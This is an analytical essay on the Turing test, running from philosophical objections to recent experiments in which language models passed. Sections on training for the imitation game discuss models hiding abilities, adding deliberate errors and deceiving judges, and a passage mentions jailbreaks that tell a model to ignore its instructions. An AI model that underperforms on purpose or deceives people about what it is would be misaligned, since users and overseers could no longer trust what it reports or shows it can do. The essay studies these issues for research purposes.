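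Shieber agrees that passing doesn't logically guarantee intelligence, and claims only that no machine that obeys the laws of physics could pass by memorising. Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot have defended Turing in a similar way. As McDermott reports their argument, Turing never defined thinking. He needed to claim only that, in the actual world, machines that do well in the game think, and an impossible machine is no counterexample to that. This seems right for anyone who wants to test a real system. But Block's machine still shows that very different processes could produce the same replies, and a tester may care which process produced them.

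McDermott challenges the view, which nearly everyone accepts, that the table would be stupid. If people wrote its replies, he thinks the judge is really talking to those people, with a delay. He imagines a crowd of actors who prepare replies to everything the judge might type next. The judge is plainly talking to the actors. The same holds if they work two or three remarks ahead, and McDermott sees no point at which it stops being true, even if they prepare replies for every possible conversation before the test begins. Block had compared his machine with a two-way radio, which also passes on other people's intelligence, but he saw a difference because the judge's questions never reach the people who wrote the machine's replies. McDermott doesn't think the delay matters.

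McDermott considers a table of replies that no person wrote. He supposes that scientists have a program that accurately models Aunt Bertha's mind. During a one-hour test, the program could pass through only a finite number of internal states, and it would almost certainly never return to an earlier one. An automatic procedure could therefore convert it into a tree in which each remark by the judge leads to the next state and reply. McDermott regards this tree as an optimised version of the same program, with the same intelligence, that runs for only one hour. He argues that anyone who attributes mental states to the original program should also attribute them to the tree.

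This last step is open to doubt. If someone uses a calculator to fill in a multiplication table, the table gives the same answers as the calculator but does no multiplying. In the same way, all the thinking may have happened while the program was being converted, leaving only a record of it. Anyone who thinks, as Block does, that intelligence depends on how a machine arrives at its replies has a reason to treat the program and the tree differently. McDermott's argument still makes it harder to call the table stupid without further explanation. On either view, something intelligent had to exist for the table to pass, whether it was the table itself, the people who wrote it or the program it came from.

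### Judges and darts

Shieber's calculation only works if judges choose conversations at random, with every conversation equally likely and each choice independent of the others. He acknowledges in a footnote that real judges will adapt their questions to what they have already seen, and that this could in theory make errors much rarer. A judge who keeps probing weak spots would expose a machine sooner, but many judges make small talk about things like the weather and hobbies instead.

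Suppose that small talk makes up 5 per cent of all possible conversations, and that a program handles 95 per cent of small talk sensibly but only 10 per cent of everything else. It would reply sensibly in about 14 per cent of all possible conversations, well below the lower threshold of one half. But if judges chose small talk 90 per cent of the time, they would find its replies sensible in about 86 per cent of their conversations, well above the pass mark. Holding more conversations chosen in the same way would make the false pass more certain.

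Choosing evenly from all conversations has no clear meaning. McDermott counts about 7 × 10<sup>988</sup> possible strings of 500 characters, nearly all of them gibberish, so a judge who picked evenly among them would learn only how the machine reacts to gibberish. Shieber's estimate of one bit per character, by contrast, assumes that the judge writes ordinary English, where some remarks are far more likely than others. The tester has to decide how likely each kind of conversation should be, and the result certifies a capacity only for that mixture of conversations.

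The judge must also recognise a sensible reply. Unlike the verifier in the graph example, the judge may make mistakes, such as accepting a confident but false answer about chemistry. If the judge overlooks half of all bad replies, an agent that replies sensibly half the time will appear to do so three quarters of the time, and Shieber's margin disappears. Holding more conversations does not help, because the judge will keep making the same mistakes.

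Bradford and Wollowski avoided this problem in their earlier formalisation by giving the judge mathematical claims to check. They reverse the usual roles, so the questioner is the prover, who knows a claim is true, and the person and the machine help verify it. A checker who can question two powerful provers separately, as a detective might question two suspects, can verify harder claims than a checker with only one. Bradford and Wollowski assume the person is powerful enough to act as a second prover, while the machine can solve only problems that computers can handle in a reasonable time. Under these assumptions, the judge can complete the hardest checks with the person's help but not with the machine's.

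With one prover, the checker can verify the problems in a class called PSPACE, which a computer can solve with a manageable amount of memory. With two provers, it can verify the problems in NEXPTIME, a class that includes problems whose proofs may be exponentially long. Bradford and Wollowski's main theorem says that if their test fails to distinguish people from machines, then either the two classes are the same or the problems that people can solve by exchanging symbols are exactly those in PSPACE. Nobody has proved that the classes differ. Shieber considers the theorem's implications unclear because its assumptions are so strong. Passing this test would not prove intelligence either, and Bradford and Wollowski do not claim that it would. It would suggest that they had overrated people, underrated machines or guessed wrongly about the two classes.

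### Transcripts and relays

Shieber points out that the Turing test, like an interactive proof, convinces only the verifier who asked the questions, which limits what a pass can establish. In the graph protocol, a verifier already knows the right answers and could forge a perfect transcript by writing them in. A judge could likewise invent a sensible conversation, or ask only about subjects that the program handles well. Researchers call the second practice a "cooked demo", and Shieber says it has made many of them sceptical of published transcripts. A reviewer of his paper objected that readers have to trust published experiments too. Shieber agreed, and the remedy in both cases is for other people to repeat the test with their own questions.

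The other resemblance is that a prover can cheat by taking part in two proofs at once. Block describes a chess player who faces two grandmasters at once and plays brilliantly against both by copying each one's moves in the game against the other. In cryptography, an impostor can similarly prove a false identity by passing messages between the verifier and the real person. Shieber gives a six-line program that does this in the Turing test by sending whatever each of two judges types to the other. Both judges receive sensible replies because a person is writing them, but they may soon become suspicious because each expects to ask the questions.

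Organisers can prevent this by cutting the machine off from outside help. But the argument about storage does not rule out a relay program, which is tiny and memorises nothing yet can keep up a conversation for hours. Even after ruling out a table, organisers therefore have to establish separately that the machine produces its own replies.

### Compact machines

Even if the judges choose their questions well, make no mistakes and isolate the machine, Shieber's argument shows only that the machine can converse in general without having memorised every conversation. Concluding that the machine is intelligent requires a revised premise 2, that any agent with this capacity is intelligent. Shieber doesn't try to prove this premise. He says that he has refuted Block's argument against the test, and that some other argument against the test might succeed.

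Many kinds of program may fall between a complete table and a human mind, using less space than the table without doing much thinking. In McDermott's example, the judge says "My name is Pradeep" and later asks the machine to repeat the name. A table needs a separate set of branches for every possible name, while a program that stores the name in a labelled slot needs only one set. Block speculated that a limited number of trees combined with such tricks might be enough to match most people in a Turing test. McDermott replied that the slot saves almost nothing compared with the size of the tree, and that nobody had found a list of tricks that could match people without solving the hard problems of language and reasoning. He thought that people who say a simple program could pass are imagining a longer version of a toy chatbot.

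McDermott was right about the chatbots of his time, which anyone could expose with a few questions. He was also confident that no chatbot could pass the hour-long test he had in mind. Large language models have since passed tests of around five minutes, and they are not tables of conversations. A model with a trillion internal settings of 16 bits each stores 1.6 × 10<sup>13</sup> bits. If all of them held a lookup table, it could cover only about 44 bits of the judge's typing, or nine words. Language models do memorise some passages from their training text, but they can't have stored a reply to everything a judge might type in five minutes.

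Systems that have passed imitation tests fit the description in Shieber's revised premise if they can reply sensibly in general. Anyone who accepts that they can must either call them intelligent in his sense or reject the premise. A critic can avoid this choice by denying that they have the general capacity, arguing that the judges asked too narrow a range of questions or missed too many bad replies. But then the passes do not meet Shieber's conditions, and the tests that people actually run prove much less than the ideal one.

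Calling the models intelligent is consistent and fits the comparison with fluent Italian, but it means accepting that nothing about how a model works, apart from being a table, could count against its intelligence. Tables were banned because memorising seemed the wrong way to produce the replies, and there may be other wrong ways. A model might, for example, combine patterns from human writing well enough to satisfy a judge while lacking abilities that a person who talked like that would have. Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, argues that reducing a language model's error in predicting text is equivalent to increasing how long it can survive in a Turing test. If so, a developer can lengthen the test that a model passes by making it better at predicting what people write, without checking for anything else that intelligence might require.

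Rejecting the premise also creates a problem for the critic, who can no longer point to a giant table and has to say what a compact system that converses well is missing. Block's answer was richness of information processing. Language models process information far more richly than a table does, but Block did not say how rich the processing must be, or of what kind. Without a more exact answer, neither side can show whether a model that passes is intelligent.

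## If a pass is not proof, what is it evidence of?

The philosopher James Moor thought it was a mistake to expect proof from the Turing test, because people can't observe each other's thinking and so never have proof that others think. They suppose that their neighbours think because this explains what the neighbours say and do. In *An analysis of the turing test* (1976), Moor argued that a machine's behaviour can support the same explanation. On this view, a pass is inductive evidence that the machine thinks, and later discoveries can outweigh it.

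Moor opposed the common reading of the test as an operational definition, under which a machine is intelligent if and only if it passes. Under such a definition, nothing discovered later could count against a pass. *The Status and Future of the Turing Test* (2001) gives the example of a machine that passes and then turns out to have had a person operating it by remote control. Anyone who had treated the pass as evidence could change their mind. Turing's own words support Moor on this point. In a 1952 radio broadcast, Turing said, "I don't want to give a definition of thinking."

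The Stanford Encyclopedia criticises Moor for writing as if a machine passes or fails once and for all. The evidence becomes stronger with more sessions and with more expert judges and human players. It would weaken again if judges in a run of later sessions exposed the machine with the same question every time.

### Dennett's quick probe

Moor's inference also requires that machines without intelligence would usually fail. The philosopher Daniel Dennett explained why he expected them to in *Can Machines Think?* (1985, reprinted in 2004). He compared the Turing test to a quick test of whether a city is great, which the city passes if, on a randomly chosen day, a visitor can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt, watch professional sport and eat a particular French fish dish for lunch. None of these things makes a city great, but a city that offers all of them almost certainly offers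 thousands of others that the visitor hasn't checked.

In the same way, a judge can raise only a few subjects, but a machine that copes with whatever comes up probably has many abilities that the judge didn't test. Dennett called this the quick-probe assumption. He saw that a city could cheat. The chamber of commerce in Great Falls, Montana, could hire some musicians, a few basketball players and a cook, and rent a cheap Rembrandt. This would fool the visitor and cost far less than turning Great Falls into a great city.

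Cheating is this easy only when the organisers know what the visitor will look for, which is why the judge must be free to ask anything. Dennett tested CYRUS, a program that answered questions as if it were the American secretary of state Cyrus Vance. It handled the kinds of question its designer had anticipated well. But it could not say whether it had ever met a female head of state, although it easily answered closely related questions. A demonstration limited to expected questions would have hidden this gap.

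The judge must also be skilled enough to use this freedom. Suppose a program answers badly on one subject in ten. A judge who picks 20 subjects at random and recognises every bad answer has an 88 per cent chance of catching it at least once. If the judge notices only half of the bad answers, the chance falls to 64 per cent.

Before Dennett wrote, the philosopher Keith Gunderson had already challenged this assumption. He compared Turing to a salesman who calls a vacuum cleaner "all-purpose" when all it does is suck up dust. He argued that winning the game is just one of the many things a thinking being can do. The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that conversation draws on memory, arithmetic, the rules of games, some knowledge of politics and much else, and calls it "inconceivable" that a machine could excel at the game but do badly at every other task.

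That reply is convincing against the vacuum cleaner, but it establishes less than Dennett needs. Orchestras and good restaurants tend to occur together because large, rich populations pay for both. In people, conversation and other abilities occur together because the same brain and upbringing produce them. A machine that acquired the ability to converse in some other way may have a different mix of abilities, so the judge would need a reason to expect the mix found in people.

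### French's seagulls

The psychologist Robert French (1990), in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, agreed with Turing that any machine that passed would be intelligent, but objected that the test would reject nearly every other kind of intelligence. He describes an island where the only flying animals are seagulls. Two philosophers there cannot define flight, so they agree to certify a machine as flying only if they cannot tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Their test correctly rejects stones and soap bubbles, but it also rejects helicopters, jets, bats, hummingbirds and probably any seagull from another island.

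French thought judges could expose any machine that had not lived a human life by asking what he called subcognitive questions, which reveal the unconscious associations between a person's ideas. In one example, the judge asks for a rating from 0 to 10 of "Flugblogs" as the name of a new breakfast cereal. French argued that most English speakers would dislike the name because its sound calls up words like "ugly", "thug", "blob" and "bog". The similar word "Flugly" sounds quite plausible as a name for a child's teddy bear, because it also suggests "snugly" and "cuddly". No dictionary contains either word, so the machine cannot look up the answer.

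Before the test, the judge asks a sample of people 50 to 100 such questions and averages their ratings. The judge then picks the candidate whose ratings are closer to those averages. Asking many questions helps because small differences add up. If the real person were closer to the average on only 60 per cent of the questions, a judge who asked 100 questions and chose the candidate who was closer on more of them would still identify the person about 97 per cent of the time.

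An intelligent being with a different body or history would do badly at this. French imagines someone exactly like a human being except that their eyes are on their knees. This person would have different experiences of riding a bicycle, wearing long trousers and walking down a crowded corridor, and would therefore form different associations. The judge would detect the difference from the ratings, though nobody thinks intelligence depends on where the eyes are.

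French argues that banning such questions would not help because ordinary questions draw on the same associations. One example is a question that asks for a rating of dry leaves as hiding places. No definition of "dry leaves" mentions hiding, but anyone who has played in a pile of them knows that a person could hide there. A test of intelligence ought to examine this ability to make analogies and stretch categories. French concluded that the Turing test certifies "culturally-oriented human intelligence", and that people interested in intelligence in general need a theory of it more than a test.

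French claimed that the questions detect a human upbringing and, separately, that a machine without one could not learn to answer them. The second claim is much weaker. Turney (2001), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, replied that a disembodied computer could find the associations in text. His program searched 350 million web pages and scored how much more often two words appeared together than they would by chance. The rejoinder *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions* reported that the program failed on even simple questions because it did not account for context or how the ideas were related. It added that a clever judge would expose such a program even if it could answer many of the questions.

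Language models learn from far more text than Turney's program searched, and they take context into account, so the rejoinder's diagnosis does not apply to them. Experiments would have to show whether their ratings match people's closely enough over a hundred questions. If they do, French's questions will still not test intelligence, and they will no longer detect a human upbringing, because a machine can learn the associations from what people have written.

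The Stanford Encyclopedia doubts that people's ratings are as uniform as French supposed. At least one of its authors finds "Flugly" a terrible name for a teddy bear because it resembles a rude word from his student days. The entry also doubts that many judges would think of polling people in advance. If so, the test is easier for unusual minds to pass, but only because the judges miss differences that a better judge would find.

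Proudfoot instead replies that Turing's test excludes the tricky questions computer scientists use to unmask chatbots. Excluding them would help answer French's objection, but it weakens the evidence from a pass, since Dennett's quick probe depends on letting the judge ask them. Defenders of the test cannot easily avoid this tradeoff, because the questions that make a pass impressive also make an intelligent but unusual machine more likely to fail.

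### Hayes and Ford's con artist

In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), the computer scientists Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford argued that the test had become a burden on artificial intelligence research. They compared it to an experiment designed to detect nothing. The machine passes when judges find no difference between it and a person, but they might have found one if they had looked harder or asked something else. A pass therefore doesn't show whether the machine is intelligent or the judge was not clever enough.

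Statistics can answer part of this objection. If judges are right in 500 of 1,000 three-party games, their true accuracy is probably between 47 and 53 per cent, so the tester has learned that any difference they can detect is small. But that range applies only to similar judges asking similar questions, and running more games with them would not show how a more perceptive judge would do.

Hayes and Ford's other main objection is that imitating a person is the wrong goal. A dog could never win the game, though dogs clearly have some form of cognition, and useful software is often valuable because it is unlike a person. Like French, they compare the problem to flight. Early inventors copied beaks, feathers and flapping wings because they did not know which parts mattered. The Wright brothers and others made progress when they stopped imitating birds and treated lift, power and stability as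 separate problems.

According to Hayes and Ford, a machine can win only if it seems human in everything it says, and in the three-party game it must also persuade the judge that the real person is the machine. It therefore has to monitor the impression it makes and hide any talent that people lack. They call the result "an artificial con artist". One early contest program mistyped words on purpose and then corrected them at human speed.

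Some of their criticisms go too far. One player in every game must be judged a machine, but this does not mean that half of humanity would fail, as they claim. If judges are guessing, each person instead loses about half of their games. The game can also measure partial success, because win rates are a matter of degree and a tester can choose easier or harder human opponents. Their complaint, which Whitby also makes in *Why The Turing Test is AI's Biggest Blind Alley*, is that it can detect only complete success. However, designers cannot learn from a win rate which ability to work on next.

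French himself later gave up on imitation as an aim. French (2012), in *Moving beyond the Turing Test*, argued that computers should interact with people and not imitate them. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, went further and described a measure of intelligence with no human target at all. They imagine placing an agent in every environment that a computer could simulate, and add up its results:

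Intelligence of agent *π* = Σ 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> *V*(*π*, *μ*)

Here *V* is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment *μ*, and *K* is the length of the shortest program that describes that environment, so simple environments count for more. A being with eyes on its knees would not score lower for that difference, because nobody compares its answers with a person's. But no algorithm can compute *K* in general, so a usable test would have to approximate it. The test would also have to sample a limited number of environments, and choosing them would bring back some of the arguments about which questions to ask.

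### Passing without intelligence, failing with it

Critics of the Turing test describe two different errors. The test could pass something unintelligent, such as Block's lookup table, or fail something intelligent, such as the being with eyes on its knees. The first possibility makes a pass less convincing, and the second makes a failure less convincing. A change to the test can reduce one error and increase the other. French's questions, for example, would expose many unintelligent imitators, but any mind that had not grown up among people would fail them too.

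Turing saw that an intelligent machine might fail his test. He noted that a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic, and asked whether a machine might do a kind of thinking that is "very different from what a man does". He called this objection very strong, but said that it need not trouble anyone if a machine could play the game well.

Copeland's point that Turing never defined thinking, which served as a reply to Block, therefore also answers French. Proudfoot reports that Copeland and Moor both hold that Turing did not offer the game as a condition every intelligent being must meet. On this reading, French's argument does not contradict Turing. The islanders likewise pass no judgement on a machine that fails their seagull test.

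Proudfoot adds that whether the test is biased towards humans depends on what people mean by "thinking". If insects and people both think, a test that only a human-like mind can pass is too narrow. But human beings may be the standard for the word, as a metal bar in Paris was once the standard for the metre. In that case, likeness to people is the right thing to measure.

Copeland's reading works well when people use the test as evidence, because they can consider the machines that pass and draw no conclusion about those that fail. It doesn't help when the test is a training target. The training algorithm adjusts the model to fail less often, even when the model failed because its answer was too good.

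Judges sometimes penalise good answers. Legg and Hutter mention a human player whom judges took for a machine. One judge explained that "no human being would have that amount of knowledge about Shakespeare". A model trained on verdicts like this would learn to display less knowledge of Shakespeare, and might also lose some of that knowledge.

The invented figures below show how this might work for arithmetic. A judge asks the model to do a hard sum, and the model can reply in three ways.

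| Reply to the sum | Answers that are correct | Judge takes the model for human |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 100% | 20% |
| After 30 seconds | 100% | 45% |
| After 30 seconds, with occasional slips | 80% | 50% |

Training on the judge's verdict favours the bottom row. The user has to wait for answers, and the slips make a fifth of them wrong, but the reward reflects neither problem. The reward is also the same whether the model can work out the right answer but gives a wrong one, or can no longer work it out. Telling these apart would require a separate arithmetic test in which wrong answers earn no reward.

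Hiding an ability convincingly can itself be intelligent if the machine works out its deceptions as it goes along. Turing's machine must know which sums people find hard and what kind of mistakes they make, and a good impostor needs a detailed understanding of other people. But the delays and typing errors that a designer adds require no such understanding from the machine, and a judge who sees only the conversation may not notice the difference.

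Gonçalves's 2025 defence avoids much of this problem by excluding machines that someone has engineered to pass. The forum post *The flawed Turing test* uses Goodhart's law to reach a similar conclusion, that the test can serve as evidence if it is not also a target. Its example is an AI built to track rats that passes the test without any preparation. This would be far more impressive than a pass by a chatbot designed for the purpose, because the rat-tracker's conversation would have no obvious explanation except some broader ability.

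### From likeness to intelligence

The essay *Turing’s Brainchild* compares the Turing test to the net on a basketball hoop, which replaces an unreliable judgement about whether the ball went in with a plain fact. The comparison is only partly apt, because putting the ball through the hoop is scoring a basket by definition, and most people don't define intelligence as fooling a judge. A pass proves only that the judges in that test did not tell the machine from a person.

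Suppose that 500 students each spend five minutes exchanging typed messages with a model and a person, and pick the model as the human half the time. The result is direct evidence that the model resembles people like those who took part closely enough that similar students, asking similar questions in five minutes of typing, cannot tell them apart. It is not yet evidence about experts, hour-long conversations or speech.

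A tester who concludes that people in general cannot tell the model from a human must assume that better judges with more time would also have failed. A tester who concludes that the model can converse sensibly on any subject must also assume, as Shieber's argument does, that the questions covered a fair range and that the judges could recognise bad answers. Testers can check these assumptions by recruiting experts, extending the conversations and having specialists read the transcripts.

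Inferring other abilities from conversation, such as planning a project or learning a new game, is a further step. *AI Evaluation* (Hernández-Orallo, 2016) distinguishes testing how well a system does a task from testing what it is able to do or learn. Winning the imitation game is a task, and Dennett's quick-probe assumption connects it to those wider abilities. The connection is weaker for a model trained to win, just as hiring an orchestra would be little evidence that Great Falls is a great city. Testers can also examine the other abilities directly, and a pass then adds little to what they know.

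The last step is to call those abilities intelligence, and no experiment can settle whether that step is justified. Someone who thinks intelligence consists of abilities would accept it. Block would first want to know how the machine produces its answers, and Searle would reject the step however the machine produced them.

Proudfoot's interpretation of Turing removes most of these steps. She objects that Moor's inductive reading treats the game only as a way of gathering evidence, when Turing was also interested in what intelligence is. In 1948 he called intelligence an "emotional concept" and said that whether a machine thinks depends as much on the observer as on the machine. On her reading, a machine thinks if the judges in the game respond to it as a thinking thing, so their reaction is part of what makes it intelligent and not just evidence of something inside it.

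This fits Turing's remarks better than the idea that he was simply collecting evidence. But it also implies, awkwardly, that a machine trained on judges' verdicts would become intelligent by learning only how to produce the right reaction in a properly suspicious judge. Someone who accepts this can use the test as a training target without worrying that a machine might pass without being intelligent. Anyone who doesn't accept it needs evidence that the training has improved something besides the machine's win rate.

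## What was measured when language models passed?

In March 2025 the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen released what they described as the first evidence that a machine can pass the three-party form of the Turing test. Judges had up to five minutes to question a person and a machine side by side. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) report that judges picked OpenAI's language model GPT-4.5 as the human in 73 per cent of its games. In earlier three-party tests, judges had identified older language models as the machine more than 90 per cent of the time.

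### The two five-minute experiments

Jones and Bergen ran the experiment first with 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego, and then with 158 people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants. They preregistered both experiments, recording their hypotheses in advance. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human partner. The judge saw the two conversations side by side on a screen that looked like a messaging app. The machines replied after a delay based on message length, so that an instant answer would not give them away. The median round contained eight messages and lasted 4.2 minutes.

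The machines were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and its older GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMA-3.1-405B, and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows hand-written rules. GPT-4.5 and LLaMA ran under two sets of instructions, one of which included a persona prompt describing the kind of character the model should play.

| System | Persona prompt | Win rate, students | Win rate, Prolific | Win rate, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
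| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B | Yes | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B | No | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | Does not apply | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The study included ELIZA to check whether the judges were paying attention. If they had chosen at random, every machine would have won about half its games, and a 50 per cent win rate would not have been evidence of good imitation. The judges picked ELIZA as the human much less than half the time, so they were paying enough attention to notice a poor imitation.

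By Jones and Bergen's criterion, a model passed if its win rate was not significantly below 50 per cent. When the number of games is small, a model can meet this criterion even if its true win rate is well below 50 per cent. LLaMA with the persona prompt won 49 of its 108 games against students, which is compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 36 to 55 per cent. LLaMA and GPT-4.5 both passed with the Prolific judges even without the persona prompt, in samples of 70 and 76 games. The evidence is much stronger for GPT-4.5 with the prompt, which won 185 of 254 games and had a win rate significantly above 50 per cent with both students and Prolific judges.

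GPT-4.5's win rate of 73 per cent is an odd result for a test of whether a model is indistinguishable from a person. The judges did notice a difference, and usually took it for a sign that the model was the human. Someone who reversed every verdict would have been right 73 per cent of the time. Jones and Bergen reply that people also vary in how human they seem. One real person might win most games against another because of personality or writing style, and a model can win in the same way. That is a fair defence of calling the result a pass, but it also means that the judges were comparing how human the two partners seemed.

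### Optimising by hand

Both sets of instructions told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and that its goal was to convince the judge it was human. Both also explained the game and included recent news and facts the human participants would know, such as the current psychology courses or the payment for taking part. The persona prompt also gave the model the character of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

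With this addition, GPT-4.5's win rate rose from 36 to 73 per cent, and LLaMA's rose from 38 to 56 per cent. Adding the description of a shy teenager changed the models' instructions but not their parameters, so the higher win rates don't show that the models became more intelligent.

Jones and Bergen found the character by trial and error. They evaluated five prompts and seven language models in an exploratory study, then took the best performers into the main experiments. This was optimisation by hand, a small-scale version of what a training algorithm does, except that they adjusted the instructions instead of the model's internal settings. Because they tested their choice again in new experiments, the 73 per cent win rate is not just the luckiest figure from the exploratory round. But people had adjusted the system to win, so the figure is weaker evidence of any wider ability than it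 would be for a model nobody had prepared.

The researchers argue that needing a prompt does not undermine the pass, because every program requires instructions. A language model without any would fail simply because it would admit to being an AI. Developers could also train the same behaviour into a model, which would then need no prompt. This answers the complaint that prompting is cheating, but the researchers still share the credit with the model. They chose a character that judges would believe in, and the model kept it up while strangers asked unpredictable questions. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) quotes Bergen making much the same distinction. He said the models can appear human-like but may be less able "to figure out what it would take". Turing had expected his machine to work this out, or at least to have a programmer's knowledge of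 it built in.

The character did not have to resemble its human competitors. Participants from Prolific were 39 years old on average, and GPT-4.5, playing someone about half that age, beat them slightly more often than it beat the students. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how well a player fits the judge's idea of a person, or fails to fit the judge's idea of an AI. They suggest that the human players might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to act like an introverted 19-year-old and use slang. Testing this would be useful because it would separate the effect of the character from the effect of the player.

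A less convincing argument is that superficial tricks alone cannot explain success, because a model must seem more human than the real person it is compared with. The comparison does make the test harder than a two-party one. But if judges treat slang as a sign of a human author, a model that uses it can beat a real person who writes in careful sentences, without being better at anything else.

### What the judges asked

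The transcripts show more directly which abilities the judges were probing. Jones and Bergen sorted the games by the kinds of question in them, and a game could fall into several categories.

| What the judge did | Share of games |
|---|---|
| Made small talk about daily activities or personal details | 61% |
| Asked about opinions, emotions, humour or experiences | 50% |
| Asked directly whether the partner was human | 19% |
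| Asked about the partner's situation, such as the weather or the game's screen | 13% |
| Tested knowledge or reasoning | 12% |

Turing's own sample questions, about a sum, a chess position and a sonnet, would mostly belong in the last row. Dennett's quick-probe assumption relied on judges who could ask about any subject. These judges could, but most of them just chatted. The result is good evidence that the models can handle a few minutes of casual conversation, but rather poor evidence about their reasoning, which most judges never tested. The models might have answered harder questions well, but their win rates don't measure that.

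When judges explained their verdicts, 27 per cent of the reasons concerned style, such as a typing error, and 23 per cent concerned the flow of the conversation, such as a partner who kept avoiding questions. Many judges reported only a gut feeling. Verdicts tended to be more accurate when the judge cited how directly a partner dealt with questions, or said that the partner didn't know something any AI should know. A model that answered a hard question perfectly could therefore have been judged a machine because of it, like the human contestant who knew too much about Shakespeare.

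Even some of ELIZA's wins came about in this way. Several judges chose ELIZA because it did not behave as they expected an AI to. One thought that an AI would not be so rude. Their idea of AI came from modern chatbots, which are helpful and polite, and ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, happened not to fit it. Jones and Bergen accept that some judges may also have been gullible or careless, which could account for part of ELIZA's 23 per cent win rate.

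The few judges who typed nonsense or tried jailbreaks were the most accurate. Jailbreaks are messages meant to make a model abandon its instructions, for instance by telling it to ignore everything it had read before. Asking about the weather or human experiences was the least effective. Jones and Bergen point out that models learn from a great deal of writing about experiences such as being in love, so these may be easy to imitate. They also caution that jailbreaks may not explain the judges' accuracy, since skilful judges may have been more likely to think of them. A jailbreak that works reveals a tendency of language models that a developer might remove without making the model more capable.

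The students were better judges than the Prolific participants. They asked more questions about logic and mathematics, but this probably does not explain the gap, because they were also more accurate with nearly every other kind of question. They may have benefited from questioning fellow students, whom they could expect to know the latest slang or the places to eat on campus. Even so, they picked GPT-4.5 over a real student from their own university most of the time.

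The win rate measures fairly directly how well a model can make a stranger believe something false. "The Turing test is a game about lying for the models," Jones told Dolan, adding that the models seem to be very good at it. Nobody needs to settle what intelligence is to find out whether a fraudster could use a language model to pose as a person in a short chat. These experiments come close to testing that, although the judges knew that one of their partners was a machine, and a fraudster's victim usually would not.

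### Machines as judges

If judges cannot tell a machine from a human, they may be poor judges. In *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues examined this by having both people and AI systems judge human and machine answers. The September 2025 version of their preprint covers 72,191 trials, 1,916 human judges and ten AI judges.

People and AI models did six tasks, three in language and three in vision. In the language tasks, they wrote captions for images, gave the word that another word brought to mind, and held text conversations. In the vision tasks, they named the main colour of an image, listed three things they saw in it, or looked around it while a camera tracked their eyes (the models instead generated a plausible path of eye movements). A judge saw a single answer or transcript and said whether it came from a human or a machine. Since this is the two-party form,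 the researchers averaged the judges' accuracy on human answers and on machine answers. A judge who guessed would average 50 per cent.

| Task | People's accuracy on human answers | People's accuracy on machine answers | People's average | Trained AI judge's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image captions | 67% | 46% | 57% | 78% |
| Word association | 58% | 47% | 53% | Higher than people's |
| Conversation | 66% | 47% | 57% | 66% |
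| Main colour | 55% | 61% | 58% | Lower than people's |
| Objects in an image | 53% | 63% | 58% | 81% |
| Eye movements | 63% | 50% | 57% | 80% |

People did only slightly better than guessing at all six tasks. The trained AI judges did better than people at five of them, although they were simple programs. Each converted an answer into a list of numbers and learned from labelled examples to tell human answers from machine ones. The caption judge did not receive the images. The conversation judge received only one sentence at a time, while people had the whole transcript.

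Part of this advantage came from practice, because the programs had seen far more labelled examples than the people had. Zhang and colleagues ran another comparison in which some people received feedback on a small number of trials and the programs trained on the same number. People did better than the programs on captions and colours, the two were about level on conversation, and the programs did better on word association, objects and eye movements. The programs also had some trouble with machines they had not trained on. They still beat people on captions and word association, but did slightly worse on conversation.

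Human judges and the trained program did not always pick up on the same signs. In the conversation task, a chatbot called Blenderbot was the hardest machine for people to detect and the easiest for the program. Its sentences evidently contained a regularity that people reading for meaning overlooked. Blenderbot's conversation was therefore still distinguishable from a person's, even though it passed with human judges. The result also shows that a learned judge can predict human judgments poorly, which matters if it is used as a source of reward.

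The eye-movement task shows that a pass can mean little when the judges cannot recognise a model's mistakes. Most people do not know what a normal path of eye movements looks like. In some trials, Zhang and colleagues laid identical eye movements over different images, and people judged correctly only half the time. They recognised blatant fakes, such as one fixed point repeated throughout the trial, in 82 per cent of cases.

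The study also compared success at imitation with success at the task itself. The captioning model GIT scored higher than BLIP on standard measures of caption quality, yet people found BLIP's captions harder to tell from human ones. Across the models, the two kinds of score were only weakly related. They can differ because a machine and a person can make the same mistake, or give different answers that are both correct. Training a captioning model to pass for human may therefore not make its captions more accurate.

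Most of these conversations came from models that were old by the time the paper appeared, and the judges only read them. The results still have some use, but a judge who can ask questions is in a much stronger position. When the researchers ran a live three-party test on mobile phones with GPT-3.5, judges identified the model every time. Some of the clues were crude, since the model might decline a question on the grounds that it was an AI program, and its replies differed from people's in length and timing. In a follow-up using LLaMA-3-70B with its safeguards switched off, 28 judges made some mistakes over 188 trials, but they got better at detecting the model as the number of exchanges grew.

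### More time and better judges

Jones and Bergen's third experiment tripled the length of each game to exactly fifteen minutes. They recruited 205 new participants from Prolific, who played 396 games with a median of 22 messages per conversation. OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt. GPT-5 won 59 per cent of its games, LLaMA won 56 per cent and ELIZA won 17 per cent. Both language models passed by the criterion of the earlier experiments. GPT-5's win rate was only marginally above one half, so the evidence that it outperformed the real people is much weaker than for GPT-4.5.

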